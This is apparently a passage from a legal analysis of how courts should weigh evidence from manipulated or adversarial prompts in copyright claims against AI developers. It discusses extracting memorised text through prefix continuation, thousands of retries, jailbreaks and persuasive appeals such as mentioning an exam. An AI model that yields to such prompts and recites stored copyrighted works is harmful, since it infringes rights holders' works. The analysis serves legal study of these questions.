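The word "proportionate" allows for some failures, so one successful jailbreak would not by itself show that a developer had broken its commitment. But a ban in the terms of use would not excuse a developer whose model recites lyrics to anyone who asks. The code leaves national courts to decide whether a particular output infringes copyright.

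### The case for and against manipulated prompts

Those who rely on adversarial evidence argue that a prompt can change what a model is willing to produce but can't give it a text it has never stored. If a researcher supplies 20 words and the model continues with 800 more from the same book, deceptive prompting does not explain where those 800 words came from. They add that outsiders have few other ways to find out what a commercial model has stored. Training a model to refuse makes stored text harder to detect, and in their view it would be odd if that protected the developer from a claim that the text is there.

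OpenAI responds that copyright law concerns what reaches the public, and that rare regurgitation does not replace a newspaper. Someone who already has an article's opening and is willing to retry thousands of times is unlikely to be doing so instead of subscribing. This is a strong argument against market harm, but it does not address whether the model holds a copy.

How much the prompt matters thus depends on what the text is supposed to prove:

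| Issue | Effect of a manipulated prompt |
|---|---|
| The model stores the work | Small, if the prompt did not supply the text and controls rule out chance |
| The output matches the work | None on the comparison of the words |
| The developer is responsible for the output | Large in a US claim based on users' infringement; possibly large in Germany |
| The output harms the work's market | Large, unless many people can use the same method cheaply |

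*Google Books* suggests that American courts will consider adversarial evidence even when assessing market harm. The appeals court considered what determined researchers could extract, and Google won because the result was a poor substitute for a book. OpenAI relies on the same test when it compares 4.4% with 16%. Under this approach, the effort behind an extraction affects its weight as evidence, but a method that recovered most of a novel in readable order would count against the developer.

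Finding a prompt can also take much more effort than using it. An expert may need weeks to discover a method that others can copy in seconds or that a programmer can build into a free tool. A court can therefore infer little about future market harm from evidence of a laborious search unless it also knows whether the method would work for other people.

Persuasive prompts make ordinary use harder to distinguish from adversarial use. In the Munich case, plain requests produced the lyrics, while the experts in *Kadrey* used prompts designed to force recitation. A student who mentions an exam and asks for the next page of a novel is making an emotional or logical appeal, perhaps without meaning to manipulate the model. If that works, a developer could hardly call it a hack, but lawyers might describe the same sentence as adversarial prompting in a brief if an expert had used it in a test.
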